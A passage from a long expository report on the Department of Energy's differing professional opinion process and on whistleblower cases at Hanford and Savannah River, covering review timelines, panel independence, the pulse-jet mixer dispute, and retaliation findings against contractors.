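On paper, the older rules were faster up to the decision. The limits in the DOE manual add up to about 12 to 14 weeks from filing to decision, depending on whether the panel's 30 days were calendar or working days. The Final Decision Manager could extend a review by up to 30 calendar days, and any longer extension needed approval from higher up. The 2011 order let the DPO Manager approve a longer schedule for any step before the final decision, with no maximum. The manager had to send the new schedule to the filer and the others involved, but did not need anyone else's agreement. The appeal schedule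 was fixed. In urgent cases, the Final Decision Manager could also tell the panel to report sooner.

Any time an employee first spent on other channels added to the total wait. If the engineer went to DOE's concerns office and it met its goal of 90 calendar days, about 13 weeks would have passed before she filed. She would then have waited up to 31 weeks for a first decision and 47 weeks for the end of an appeal. She could have shortened the total by filing right after talking to her supervisor.

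A 34-week wait hardly matters when the question is how a sealed waste container will corrode over fifty years, but even 18 weeks is far too slow for a wall that the contractor will pour next month, unless the work stops. *WTP Safety Culture Advice Potential Background Concepts*, a list of ideas for advice to DOE about safety culture at Hanford, includes a suggestion to use the process, with the comment that it "needs to be more timely". That entry is somebody's suggestion, not evidence of how long real cases took.

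### How independent the review was

The order promised a "complete, objective, independent, and impartial review", but only some of the rules meant to ensure this were binding, and the rest were aims.

| Safeguard | Strength |
|---|---|
| No panel member with authority over the filer | Firm |
| No panel member who directly took part in formulating the contested requirement or direction | Firm |
| No panel member with a direct and personal or financial interest in the outcome | Firm |
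| Reviewers other than those who made the decision or did the original work | "To the maximum extent possible" |
| One of the filer's suggested experts on the panel | "Where practicable" |
| Final Decision Manager above, or independent of, the manager who made the contested decision | "Where practicable" |
| Right of the filer to object to a panel member | None |
| Appeal to anyone outside DOE | None |

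Under the firm rules, neither the engineer's boss nor the official who had ordered the contractor to build to the thinner design could sit on the panel. The rules did not mention that official's friends, deputies or successors. An employee who worked for him and hoped for a promotion had an interest in the outcome, but the DPO Manager would have decided whether that interest was "direct and personal."

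The second and fourth rules in the table also left a gap between them. Anyone who had helped formulate the contested direction could never serve, but softer wording covered someone who had only done the original work, such as running the earthquake calculation. If very few people in DOE understood the calculation, the person who ran it might have ended up reviewing it. That could be hard to avoid in a narrow specialty, though a panel could always interview such a person instead of giving him a vote.

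The Final Decision Manager was supposed to be either independent of the manager whose decision was in dispute or that manager's superior. Allowing a superior weakened the rule, because a superior may have approved the decision or be under pressure to finish the same project. The rule also applied only where practicable, so the order did not strictly prevent the manager who made the decision from being assigned to judge the challenge to it.

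The Federal Advisory Committee Act probably also affected who served on panels. It sets requirements for groups that include outsiders and advise the government, and according to the order, it might apply if someone from outside DOE joined a panel. Full-time employees of M&O contractors were exempt, so a DPO Manager who wanted to avoid extra procedure had a reason to choose a contractor's engineer over a university professor. DOE has enough different operators that it could find a specialist who had never worked for the filer's employer, though a specialist at another contractor still depended on DOE for work.

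The most serious weakness was that the Under Secretary had so many roles. The Under Secretary chose the DPO Manager, assigned the Final Decision Manager, approved any departure from the panel's advice, settled disagreements over what action to take and heard the appeal. If the panel told DOE to thicken the wall and the Final Decision Manager refused, the Under Secretary had to agree to the refusal. If the engineer then appealed, her appeal went to the same Under Secretary, who could reject it without consulting a panel. The appeal was most useful when the panel had ruled against her, because the Under Secretary might then be considering the question for the first time.

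DOE had a reasonable case for making the final decision itself. It owns the sites and is responsible if the wall falls, and an outside panel with the power to order a redesign would need money and accountability that such panels don't have. But DOE could have kept that authority without requiring the chair to come from the department, allowing one-person panels, or denying the filer the right to see the experts' report.

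### The missing record of cases

Very little public evidence shows how the DPO process worked in practice. The web page that DOE kept until the cancellation named the DPO Managers and linked to the form, but it didn't list cases or decisions or say how many DPOs had been filed. A limited search found no cases elsewhere. Some employees may well have filed DPOs that never became public, since DOE would have had little reason to publicize a dispute about the safety of its own work.

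DOE should be able to count its DPOs, because each had a control number and a file with all the correspondence. The 2006 rules also required DPO Managers to send DOE's independent oversight office a list every two years of new cases, completed cases and cases with outstanding actions. The department's safety office had to review a sample, judge how well the process and the follow-up were working, and report to the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretaries. DPO Managers had to keep the records for at least 75 years.

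These lists and reports were for officials, though the Department of Energy promised in 2006 that the process would be "open and transparent to the maximum degree possible". The 2011 order did not repeat the promise. It replaced the two-yearly lists and sample reviews with a requirement that the safety office cover the DPO process in its "periodic assessments", but set no interval and required no report to the Deputy Secretary. It also replaced the 75-year rule with the ordinary federal records schedule.

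Without numbers, outsiders cannot tell how many people filed, how many cases the DPO Managers rejected at screening, how often a panel sided with the filer, how often DOE overruled a panel, whether DOE met the 18-week schedule or what happened to the filers' careers. This makes the cancellation very hard to judge. If DOE received two DPOs in fifteen years, supervisors might have resolved nearly every dispute, which would support the view that the process was an unnecessary layer. It could equally mean that few people dared to sign their names or that few had heard of the process. The count alone would not show which explanation was right, but the files would help because they record what each filer had already tried and how managers responded.

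The process could have had some effect even if hardly anyone used it, because a manager who knows that an engineer can take a dispute to a panel has a reason to answer her properly the first time. This is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it, and DOE's supporters could fairly reply that the same argument would justify keeping any rule forever.

The DNFSB is one of the few outside bodies that might have noticed DPOs at defense nuclear sites, and it has been losing access to information about DOE's work. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026) reported in July that the board had temporarily stopped publishing many of its routine reports on safety at those sites. The same month, DNFSB (2026) told Congress that its problems getting information from DOE were the worst in its history, and that DOE had not given it large numbers of draft safety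 directives under revision. The board did not name the DPO order, so it is unclear whether anyone there saw the plan to cancel it in time to comment.

The old case files should still exist. If the DPO Managers kept them as the order required, DOE could quickly publish a count of the cases and a summary of each decision with the names removed. If DOE doesn't, the OIG could ask for the files as part of the evaluation that Murray and Kaptur requested. One of their questions is what safety analysis DOE did before it changed the directives, and an analysis of whether DOE could safely do without the DPO process would have had to start with those files.

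## The Hanford Waste Treatment Plant dispute

Two senior managers at Hanford's Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant lost their jobs after they challenged technical decisions. Walter Tamosaitis ran research and technology for the project, and Donna Busche was its nuclear safety manager. Both worked for URS, an engineering subcontractor to Bechtel, which holds the DOE contract. The dispute reached the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the Senate and a federal appeals court. Neither appears to have filed a differing professional opinion, although the argument over the plant's mixing vessels was the kind of question the process was meant for.

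### What the plant is for

Hanford's 177 underground tanks hold about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste from plutonium production. The plant is supposed to turn that waste into glass, which is stable enough to bury. In December 2000, DOE gave Bechtel a $4.3 billion contract to design and build the plant, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegations Regarding the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant at the Hanford Site* (2020), and construction began in June 2002. All the main facilities were to begin treating waste in January 2011.

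Bechtel designed the plant, developed its technology and built it simultaneously. The inspectors concluded that this approach contributed to large cost increases and delays. It also made engineers' objections expensive to act on, because a vessel could already have been built by the time someone questioned its design.

Before the most radioactive waste becomes glass, it must pass through the Pretreatment Facility, where large vessels hold it as a slurry of liquid and solid particles. Pulse-jet mixers keep the slurry moving. These are tubes that suck up some of the liquid and then use compressed air to shoot it back at the vessel floor, a bit like a turkey baster. They have no moving parts to replace, which matters because many of the vessels sit in sealed rooms that nobody can enter once the plant is running.

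If the jets are too weak, solids collect on the floor, which creates two hazards. Radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and a layer of sludge can trap the hydrogen until a large amount escapes at once and possibly ignites. Plutonium particles are heavy, so enough of them could in principle settle together to start a nuclear chain reaction, known as a criticality.

### The argument over the mixers

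An outside review team raised 28 technical issues with the plant in 2006, including mixing, so Tamosaitis did not discover that problem. By 2010 the dispute was mainly about whether the project had solved it.

Carpenter (2014) told a Senate subcommittee in *Whistleblower Retaliation at the Hanford Nuclear Site* that Tamosaitis had raised some 50 unresolved technical concerns while Bechtel was anxious to close the remaining issues and finish construction. Bechtel maintained that it had resolved all the significant concerns, and Carpenter said it later collected millions of dollars in fees for doing so. Carpenter, a lawyer who runs the Seattle whistleblower advocacy group Hanford Challenge, sided firmly with the engineers, but much of his testimony consists of long quotations from the DNFSB and DOE's own reviewers.

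The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which had tested the mixers in 2008, also had doubts about them. The project's answer is in a set of documents that Triay (2011), then DOE's assistant secretary for environmental management, sent to the DNFSB. It makes a serious technical case:

- **The design had changed.** Since the laboratory's tests, the project had modified ten vessels. All ten got faster jets, seven got angled nozzles and three got more tubes.
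- **The laboratory's waste was unrealistically hard to mix.** It had represented the whole mixture by a single particle size and density. The particle sizes it started from went at least ten times higher than the largest primary particles ever observed in Hanford waste.
- **The laboratory had used one scaling rule for everything.** Engineers test mixing in small tanks and then work out how much faster the jets must be in a large one, using an exponent. The project used 0.33 for normal operation and 0.18 for stirring up settled solids after an accident. In a vessel ten times the size of the test tank, those exponents call for jets about 2.1 and 1.5 times as fast.
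- **The laboratory was judging the wrong thing.** It had looked at whether the jets lifted all the solids off the floor, but the project thought it was enough to keep solids from building up over time.

The project also rejected what it saw as a suggestion that it had changed its inputs to make mixing look easier. It pointed out that its assumed solids content had increased for some vessels and decreased for others.

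Competent people could disagree over this. A single particle size poorly represents waste from 177 tanks, and a laboratory that combines several cautious assumptions can make a workable design look unworkable. But accepting the project's position also required a lot of trust, because the project had changed the design, the inputs and the criteria for success since the laboratory's experiments. The same documents describe plans for larger-scale tests, which were the sensible way to settle the question but are hard to reconcile with the claim that it was already closed.

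### The removal of Tamosaitis

Tamosaitis raised the mixing question and other open issues at a project managers' meeting on July 1, 2010. Bechtel removed him from the project the next day. URS kept him on its payroll, and a year later he was in a basement cubicle in Richland, the town next to Hanford, with no meaningful work, according to the DNFSB passages that Carpenter quoted.

He took his case to the DNFSB, which held a public hearing on the plant's design in nearby Kennewick on October 7 and 8. Busche testified there as an expert witness and disagreed with DOE management's position. Very senior DOE managers rebuked her at a debriefing afterward. Witnesses differed over the exact words, but the DNFSB concluded that the managers had been strongly hostile. Busche said she felt pressured to change her testimony and refused to do so. A senior DOE official later testified that her concerns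 were valid.

### Recommendation 2011-1

In June 2011 the DNFSB sent the Secretary of Energy a formal recommendation about the plant's safety culture, meaning how willing people were to raise problems and how managers reacted. The board called the culture "flawed" and held both DOE and contractor managers responsible. It said the removal of Tamosaitis had shown other employees that managers would deal harshly with anyone who questioned current practice. It also said managers had discouraged technical dissent, especially when it threatened the budget or schedule, and had sometimes rejected it without review.

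The DNFSB also judged the employee concerns program at DOE's local office "not effective". The program was supposed to help employees when a contractor's own managers would not listen. One safety expert testified that employees did not use it and believed the people running it would bury their concerns.

The DNFSB asked the Secretary to take personal charge of the fixes, to find out whether other sites had the same problem, and to conduct a non-adversarial review of Tamosaitis's removal and treatment.

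DOE's own reviewers largely agreed with the DNFSB. In January 2012 the department's Office of Health, Safety and Security reported that a significant number of DOE and Bechtel staff were reluctant to raise safety or quality concerns, and that some groups at Bechtel feared retaliation. Of the electricians who answered a survey, 48 percent disagreed that managers enforced the plant's "zero-tolerance" policy on retaliation. Some important technical issues had stayed open for about ten years. Interviewees also gave secondhand accounts of colleagues being asked to leave matters such as pipe erosion and criticality out of reports.

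DOE then had its other sites assess themselves. The Department of Energy's *Hanford* page lists letters on self-assessments by its nuclear weapons, science and cleanup organizations in the fall of 2013, and on plans to sustain the improvements in 2014. The DNFSB closed the recommendation on July 30, 2019, eight years after issuing it.

### The dismissals and the companies' account

URS laid off Tamosaitis in October 2013, after a 44-year career, and fired Busche in February 2014. Busche was one of a few "key personnel" on the project, whose hiring or termination DOE had reserved the right to approve. Carpenter noted that the contract on Hanford's website still listed her almost a month later.

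The companies denied retaliating against either engineer. URS said it had been cutting jobs in its federal business because of tight budgets when it laid off Tamosaitis. It said it had dismissed Busche over her conduct, not her safety concerns. Both engineers testified at the Senate hearing on March 11, 2014, as did executives from Bechtel and URS.

The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the 2010 removal, because it came a day after the meeting and the DNFSB had investigated it. The layoff three years later is harder to judge. Budget cuts were real, but managers had given him nothing useful to do, which made him easy to let go. Busche's dismissal came more than three years after her testimony, which leaves room for other causes. DOE's inspector general investigated it but reported in October 2014 that he could not reach a conclusion, because the companies had withheld thousands of documents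 they considered privileged.

Tamosaitis had also filed a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor under Section 211. The department had not ruled within a year, so the law allowed him to take the case to federal court. A district judge ruled against him, but an appeals court revived his claim against his employer in March 2015. That August AECOM, which had bought URS, settled with him for $4.1 million. The settlement did not determine why he lost his job or resolve any questions about the mixers.

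Carpenter asked the senators to end DOE's practice of letting companies recover their legal costs for fighting whistleblowers under its contracts. Because of this practice, taxpayers may pay a company's lawyers when a dismissed engineer challenges it, although she has to pay her own.

### Why there was no DPO

Both engineers took their objections to their managers and then outside DOE, to the DNFSB. It is unclear whether either went to the local concerns office, which had a poor reputation. The mixing question would have suited a DPO well, because managers had taken a position, Tamosaitis thought they had not adequately considered his objections, and a hydrogen explosion would be a significant harm.

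Neither engineer seems to have publicly explained the choice, but there are some plausible reasons. Tamosaitis lost his post on the project within a day of the meeting, so he had little time to file before then. He could probably have filed afterward, but a DOE official would have made the final decision, and DOE was defending the design. The DNFSB had its own engineers, didn't answer to DOE, and held its hearing within about three months of his removal.

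For most people, the main drawback of a DPO was having to sign it, but this mattered less for Tamosaitis because managers already knew who he was. He needed a panel to compare the laboratory's assumptions with the project's and record which were right. The DNFSB's recommendation on safety culture did not make that comparison, and DOE spent years afterward on the technical question.

### How the mixing question ended

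The DNFSB had issued a separate recommendation on pulse-jet mixing in 2010. In late 2012, DOE was still revising its plan to carry out the recommendation. In July 2013, the DNFSB asked for a schedule, a detailed briefing on how DOE would show that the mixers worked reliably, and the name of the manager responsible.

In August 2012, DOE told Bechtel to halt engineering and construction on the Pretreatment Facility and the high-level waste building until Bechtel could adequately reduce the technical risks. The DOE Office of Inspector General listed problems including hydrogen accumulation, waste mixing, ventilation, and the erosion and corrosion of pipes. Bechtel later changed the design of the Pretreatment Facility and cancelled numerous purchases that it no longer needed. A whistleblower in a later case alleged that DOE had paid Bechtel to replace failed designs with standardized ones. The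 inspectors accepted that the design had changed but did not substantiate the claim that DOE had rewarded Bechtel improperly. The project also tested a standardized vessel at full scale.

As late as October 2017, the DNFSB published a technical report on flammable gas and criticality at the plant, the two hazards that follow from poor mixing. On May 15, 2019, DOE sent a letter documenting that it had resolved the DNFSB's concerns about control of the pulse-jet mixers. DOE describes the letter as covering how operators control the mixers, a narrower question than whether the jets can keep every vessel clear of sludge. No waste has yet gone through the Pretreatment Facility to test whether they can. The facility's court-ordered deadline for starting operations with radioactive waste is now the end of 2033, almost 23 years after the original date.

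Tamosaitis was therefore right that the project had not finished with the mixing problem, the position over which he lost his post. DOE itself stopped the work two years later, and took seven more years to document a resolution of the control issue. Nobody has shown that the 2010 design would have caused an explosion or a criticality, and the faster jets and angled nozzles may have fixed some of the laboratory's concerns. But if managers wait for dissenters to prove that an accident would happen, they will usually listen too late to prevent it.

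### The plant in 2026

DOE bypassed the Pretreatment Facility by treating the less radioactive waste first. Another contractor prepares this waste at the tanks and sends it directly to the low-activity waste building. Bechtel and its subcontractor began processing waste this way in late 2025, and the plant has run intermittently since then.

In April and May 2026, DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments examined how the plant handles safety problems. The department's *Independent Assessment of the Management of Safety Issues at the Hanford Site* (2026) credits Bechtel with some good work. Bechtel's staff had noticed the words "drop" and "fall" recurring in problem reports and traced a pattern of objects dropped from height. Drops had been reported nearly once a month, but only two have been reported since December 2025.

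Bechtel did much worse with problems that DOE's inspectors had pointed out. The team reviewed six earlier findings, a label the office reserves for deficiencies needing a high level of management attention. Bechtel had put all six in its lowest category and had not analyzed the causes of any. It had closed three without properly fixing the problem.

One of the three concerned emergency alarms. In 2024 inspectors had reported that people in parts of the plant could not hear them. During the response to a fire in the plant's laboratory, for example, the alarm was inaudible in the building next door. Bechtel responded with an action to clarify the wording of its communications procedure. In 2026 the alarms still could not be heard in some areas.

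Part of the trouble was how DOE passed on the findings. The local DOE office sometimes sent Bechtel a one-sentence statement of the problem and a note that the full report might contain more. Bechtel copied the sentence into its system without attaching the report, and in several cases the person who had to fix the problem guessed what the sentence meant. One of them wrote a paper concluding that no action was needed, without considering the details in the report that explained the finding. A worker's concern could lose its meaning in the same way when a concerns office refers it to a contractor.

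The inspectors judged the contractor's own employee concerns program at the plant adequately documented. Its lead attends orientation sessions for new employees and hands out contact details for DOE's program, in case someone doesn't want to use the company's. These are good signs, but they come from the written procedure and an interview with the lead, so they don't show whether employees trust the program. They also don't cover the separate program at DOE's local office, which the DNFSB called ineffective in 2011.

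### The outside route

Workers can still take safety concerns to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose home page invites DOE employees and contractors to report them through its Safety Allegations Program. But the board has lost most of its members. On October 17, 2025, it told Energy Secretary Wright that acting chairman Thomas Summers was due to leave when his term ended the next day (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2025). Patricia Lee was the only member left on the five-seat board, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. The board needs three members for a quorum, The Spokesman-Review reported. In November 2026 the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) still faulted the White House for not nominating enough members.

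The GAO warned in 2025 that a board with one member would lose the power to issue recommendations or hold hearings. The DNFSB had used both powers in the Hanford case. Summers planned to delegate some other authorities before he left, including the power to require reports from DOE, so that the staff could still investigate a concern and ask DOE for an explanation.

DOE has been answering less often. In an April letter to Wright, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported that some DOE career officials had blamed the missing quorum for the department not responding to certain requests. The DNFSB replied that DOE's legal duty to cooperate doesn't depend on a quorum. It also objected to a March 10 memo, signed by one official each from the NNSA and the cleanup office responsible for Hanford, which claimed that the Secretary can deny access when DOE decides a matter is outside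 the DNFSB's jurisdiction. The DNFSB reads the Atomic Energy Act as letting the Secretary refuse access only to a person who lacks a security clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties.

The restrictions reported so far fall mainly on weapons sites. DNFSB listed eight explicit denials in the first half of 2026, none specific to Hanford. At the Nevada site, officials redacted routine reports and schedules and cut off the staff's access to databases. Neugeboren was still reporting on the Nevada restrictions in late November (*Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, 2026). At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and takes apart nuclear weapons, the NNSA paused its support for a review of electrical testers while it considered whether the DNFSB had jurisdiction. Because the cleanup office signed the March memo, Hanford could see similar limits.

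Pantex also had the most recent known case in which workers used this route with at least partial success. They alleged problems with quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during assembly and repair. The DNFSB investigated, and on October 17, 2025, the day before Summers's term ended, it sent DOE a report with 19 opportunities to improve safety. DOE's response was due on April 15, 2026, and in July the DNFSB still listed the deadline as missed.

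## The dismissal of the concerns manager at Savannah River

Sandra Black ran the employee concerns program for Savannah River Nuclear Solutions (SRNS), the company that operates DOE's Savannah River Site near Aiken, South Carolina. SRNS fired her on January 7, 2015, ten weeks after she told federal auditors that company managers were interfering with her investigations. Unlike Tamosaitis and Busche, who had challenged technical decisions, Black investigated other people's complaints.

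The fullest account of the dismissal is the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Retaliation Complaint pursuant to Title 41 United States Code Section 4712* (2017), which the acting inspector general sent to the Secretary of Energy on January 24, 2017. Savannah River Nuclear Solutions (SRNS), a joint venture of Fluor, Newport News Nuclear and Honeywell, had held the contract to run the site since August 2008. It was still the contractor in August 2026, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2026).

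### Her record before the interview

Black started at the site in 1980 as a secretary and later worked as a laboratory supervisor, a senior engineer and a manager of industrial safety engineers. She moved to the concerns program in 1994 as its senior investigator, and SRNS made her the program's manager in November 2009.

Black received an overall rating of "Meets and Frequently Exceeds" in her last written appraisal, dated January 23, 2014. Her supervisor, vice president Beth Bilson, wrote that Black's integrity was "without question" and praised her for coping with very low staffing. Black got a raise in March. On September 8, Bilson gave her a $2,500 award for work beyond her normal level and commended her team for settling difficult issues early.

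That same month, the GAO told DOE that it wanted to visit the site for a review of whistleblower protection. Bilson made Black one of the company's contacts for the visit.

### What she told the auditors

Four days before the interview, GAO staff asked DOE for information on "productive" and "counterproductive" intervention by the SRNS general counsel's office in the concerns process. Black asked Bilson whether to discuss her difficulties with the lawyers. Bilson later confirmed that she had told Black to feel free to say anything, even if it reflected badly on SRNS.

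Black and her assistant met two GAO representatives on October 27. By Black's account, managers had tried to take concerns out of her program's hands, exposed people who had filed in confidence, and pressed her to close cases before anyone had fixed the problem. She described four cases from the previous six months:

- **Gloveboxes.** An employee alleged that SRNS had retaliated against him for reporting an incompetent subcontractor. The subcontractor serviced gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle radioactive material. Black's office substantiated his concern. The deputy general counsel told her to have the finding changed, and when she refused, went to her assistant, who also refused.
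- **Fear among nuclear safety staff.** Employees said they would not report hazards because they expected retaliation. Black's office substantiated this too, but two vice presidents took no corrective action. One of them wrote a rebuttal that identified the employees.
- **Chemical storage.** Someone complained that the company was storing excess chemicals improperly. When Black briefed executives on the investigation, one of them seemed more interested in who had filed the concern, and called that person a "rat".
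- **Unpaid lunches.** Black's office concluded that SRNS was breaking federal wage law by not paying some employees for their lunch period. The deputy general counsel pressed her to close the case and leave it to the company's lawyers.

In a complaint she later filed with the Department of Labor, Black also alleged that a top SRNS official met with her every week to try to get her to close an investigation of a potentially explosive propane system, according to the Miami Herald's *Nuclear workers say they were retaliated against for exposing wrongdoing*.

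The OIG did not decide whether all this had happened. It did not need to, because the law protects a disclosure if the employee reasonably believes it is evidence of an abuse of authority. One GAO analyst confirmed that Black had described bullying and pressure to reach the outcomes that managers wanted, but remembered two specific cases rather than four. This account is good evidence of what Black said in the interview, but not of what the managers had done.

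DOE's enforcement office later found stronger support for her allegations when it reviewed the three cases that involved safety. In a notice to SRNS that November, the Department of Energy (2017) concluded that managers had tried to change the result of the glovebox investigation, that the rebuttal had identified the person who raised the concern and others whom Black's office had interviewed, and that a senior manager had sought the name of the person who complained about the chemicals. The lunch case fell outside the worker safety rule that the office enforces.

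### From the transfer to the dismissal

The company and Black agreed on the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 27, 2014 | Black meets the GAO staff, then tells Bilson what she said |
| November 17 | Bilson tells Black that SRNS is moving her to a newly created post on workplace safety culture, at the same pay |
| November 18 | Black objects to the company's president, Carol Johnson |
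| Early December | Johnson drops the transfer and tells Black that she will stay as manager and report to Johnson |
| December 8 | The human resources office completes Black's termination papers, which Johnson wants held until after Christmas |
| December 15 | Johnson and Black meet to go over the caseload |
| December 16 | SRNS announces by email that Black will report to Johnson |
| January 7, 2015 | SRNS fires Black for "unsatisfactory job performance" |

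SRNS announced Black's new position under the president eight days after it had finished the papers to fire her. Black had welcomed the change because she thought it would make the program independent.

### The two-stage burden of proof

Black won under 41 U.S.C. 4712, the law on reprisals against contractor employees, which splits the burden of proof between the employee and the employer. The employee must first show it is more likely than not that she made a protected disclosure, that the employer knew about it, and that it contributed to the action against her. The disclosure need not have been the main reason for the action, and she can prove her case with circumstantial evidence such as timing.

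If she succeeds, the employer must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure. This is a much higher standard than "more likely than not". The higher standard makes sense because the employer made the decision and keeps the personnel files.

Black's first two points were fairly easy to establish. The GAO is on the law's list of bodies that can receive a protected disclosure, and Bilson and Johnson both admitted they knew about the interview before the dismissal. On the third point, the investigators found no direct evidence linking the interview to the dismissal, so they relied on the six weeks between the interview and the termination papers, which they considered short enough to support a link.

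SRNS then had to prove that it would have fired her anyway. It gave the OIG no documents, only interviews with current and former managers held about a year and a half after the dismissal. The lack of documents counted against the company because it had the burden of proof, whereas missing documents had left the investigation of Busche's dismissal inconclusive.

### The company's side

Explaining SRNS's actions, Bilson said she had thought for several years about moving Black, who seemed "burned out", and that the new post would have suited Black's expertise. Johnson said Black had been in the job too long, did not get on with other senior managers and took too long to resolve concerns. According to Johnson, Black was "very belligerent" at their meeting on November 18, used profane language and said the transfer "was not going to happen". Johnson then tried supervising her directly but decided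 after their first meeting in December that she was the wrong person for the job.

The company's strongest argument is the timing of the transfer. Johnson said she did not learn until the November 18 meeting that Black had spoken to the GAO. If so, she approved the transfer before she could have wanted to retaliate for the interview. But Bilson, who had told Johnson that Black had been in the job too long, had known about the interview since October 27. Because the transfer never took effect, the OIG did not consider whether it was retaliation.

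The transfer would have left Black with a job, though, and SRNS had to justify firing her. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found several problems with its explanation:

- SRNS had no record of any discipline or negative feedback before the day it fired her.
- Johnson said she had reviewed Black's past appraisals, but she did not know about the award from four months earlier.
- Johnson said the company's policy of escalating discipline applied mainly to employees below Black's level. The investigators read the policy and found no such limit.
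- SRNS argued that Black's refusal of the transfer made the dismissal necessary, but had no record that anyone had warned her of this.
- The termination notice did not mention the alleged misconduct at the November meeting.

Some of the managers' complaints were about Black doing her job. Johnson thought it disrespectful that Black made senior managers sign confidentiality agreements before she would name the people who had filed concerns. The company's procedure prohibited giving those names to anyone outside the program without the filer's written permission, so her requirement was, if anything, lenient.

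The complaint about slow cases is harder to judge. Black believed that DOE's order required her to keep a concern open until the corrective actions were complete. A manager who wants a case closed and an investigator waiting for him to fix the problem can each blame the other for the delay. Someone in Black's position might get less support today, at least at Hanford, where staff need not wait for the fix before closing a case.

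Since the company had the burden of proof, the OIG's finding does not establish that SRNS fired Black mainly because of the GAO interview. Her managers may have been just as angry that she had refused to change findings. It is less clear that the law would have protected her for that refusal alone. In an earlier ruling on her case, DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals ruled that a concerns manager's ordinary work is not automatically protected under DOE's own whistleblower rule, Part 708. The law she finally used also covers disclosures to company officials whose job is to address misconduct, so her reports to Bilson might have counted. But speaking to the GAO gave her a much simpler case.

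### Reinstatement and the penalty

Black's complaint to the OIG succeeded, but it took her more than two years to get her job back, partly because she had trouble finding the right place to complain. According to the Department of Energy Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the Matter of Sandra Black* (2015), she filed under Part 708 on the last possible day, April 7, 2015, and complained to the Department of Labor in July. She argued that each department had authority over different parts of her case. DOE dismissed her Part 708 complaint that August because its rules do not allow someone to pursue complaints in two places about the same retaliation, and it rejected her appeal on December 31.

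After the OIG issued its report, the Secretary of Energy had 30 days to deny relief or order a remedy. On February 23, 2017, the Office of Hearings and Appeals ruled that SRNS had retaliated against Black and ordered the company to reinstate and compensate her. *Energy Department Whistleblower Finally Gets Justice* (2017), by the law firm Constantine Cannon, quotes the office's conclusion that the company's lawyers had directed Black to change findings and had once tried to stop her from reporting a matter to DOE.

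The Associated Press (2017) reported that SRNS had to pay her nearly $372,000 in back pay, benefits and damages. SRNS said she would return as concerns manager on April 1 but still denied that it had fired her over the GAO review.

DOE told reporters that disciplining individual managers was up to the contractor. In November it proposed fining the company $320,000 under its worker safety rule, charging the $80,000 base penalty once for the retaliation and once for each of the three safety cases. In its announcement, the Department of Energy (2017) called the violation "particularly egregious" because senior managers had taken part. The department also criticized SRNS for not clearly telling employees how the case had ended, which could leave them afraid to report hazards.

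ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 21 No. 43* reported that SRNS had not decided whether to contest the fine. It is unclear how much the company eventually paid.

### Who supervised the concerns manager

Until December 2014 Black reported to Bilson, who was also in charge of engineering, quality assurance, internal audit, governmental affairs and public relations. Employees' concerns could easily involve the first two, and Bilson would then supervise both the investigator and the people under investigation. The storage case was an example, as Black said that Bilson also had line responsibility for the chemical program.

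Bilson nevertheless seems to have handled some of these conflicts well. Black said when she decided to report the deputy general counsel's pressure to DOE, Bilson supported her and offered to add her own name. But Bilson told Black about the transfer three weeks after the GAO interview.

Moving Black under the president removed the conflict with engineering and quality assurance, and would have made it easier for her to stand up to a vice president. But the president fired her, so direct access to the top did not protect her. Hanford's contractors and Berkeley Lab give their concerns managers the same access.

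One remedy would be to require DOE's consent before a contractor can remove its concerns manager. SRNS would then have had to explain its reasons to someone outside the company before it fired Black, and the lack of any written record would have been obvious. Such a rule would not guarantee protection, since DOE had reserved the right to approve Busche's termination and she lost her job anyway.

### The 2019 audit

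Black's dismissal frightened some of her coworkers. Wise and Fretwell reported in *Department of Energy fails to protect nuclear whistleblowers* that one told the GAO's auditors, "They fired (Sandra Black). What do you think they're going to do to me?"

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General later reviewed the employee concerns programs at SRNS and Fluor Idaho, the cleanup contractor at DOE's Idaho site, in *Implementation of Employee Concerns Programs at Selected Office of Environmental Management Sites* (2019). The auditors found no sign that either program had failed to handle concerns in a timely, thorough and objective way.

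This is a little surprising, because the SRNS files went back to fiscal year 2013 and so covered the period of the interference. But the auditors read only 35 of the 154 SRNS files and warned that the results might not apply to the rest. A file could also look good because Black and her assistant had refused to change it. The auditors did not evaluate what managers had done about substantiated concerns, which was one of the main things Black had been fighting over.

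The auditors were more worried about employees who might never file. They surveyed SRNS employees in fiscal year 2018 and used the results of a 2017 survey at Fluor Idaho. At SRNS, 1,553 of 5,760 employees responded, and 19 percent of respondents said they would not use the program. At Fluor Idaho, 399 of 1,209 responded, and 26 percent of respondents said they would not use it. The most common reason at SRNS was fear of retaliation, followed by the belief that nothing would be done. At Fluor Idaho, the most common reason was lack of trust in the company.

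Most respondents at both companies said they would use the program, and some praised it. But response rates were low, and the auditors acknowledged that the most frightened employees might not have answered.

Black's case seems to explain only part of the reluctance. A few SRNS respondents mentioned it, including one who asked what would protect everyone else if the company was willing to fire the concerns manager. But reluctance was higher at Fluor Idaho, where the auditors reported no such dismissal. A concerns investigation there had found that 15 employees, 40 percent of one organization, were reluctant to speak openly. One SRNS respondent said a manager had confronted employees after learning that someone had reported a concern about his area.

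The auditors also faulted DOE's local office at Savannah River. Its yearly assessments of the SRNS program checked, for example, whether there was a hotline and whether staff told employees when they had received and closed a concern, but not whether employees in general felt safe using the program. The office skipped the 2016 and 2017 assessments to give the program's new manager time to settle in. It reviewed the program monthly in those years, but gathered opinions only from people who had already used it.

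## What auditors found, from 2016 to 2026

The GAO review that Black was interviewed for took two years. Three senators had asked whether DOE contractor employees could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016), published that July, concluded that DOE had no reliable way to tell, and its best evidence was discouraging.

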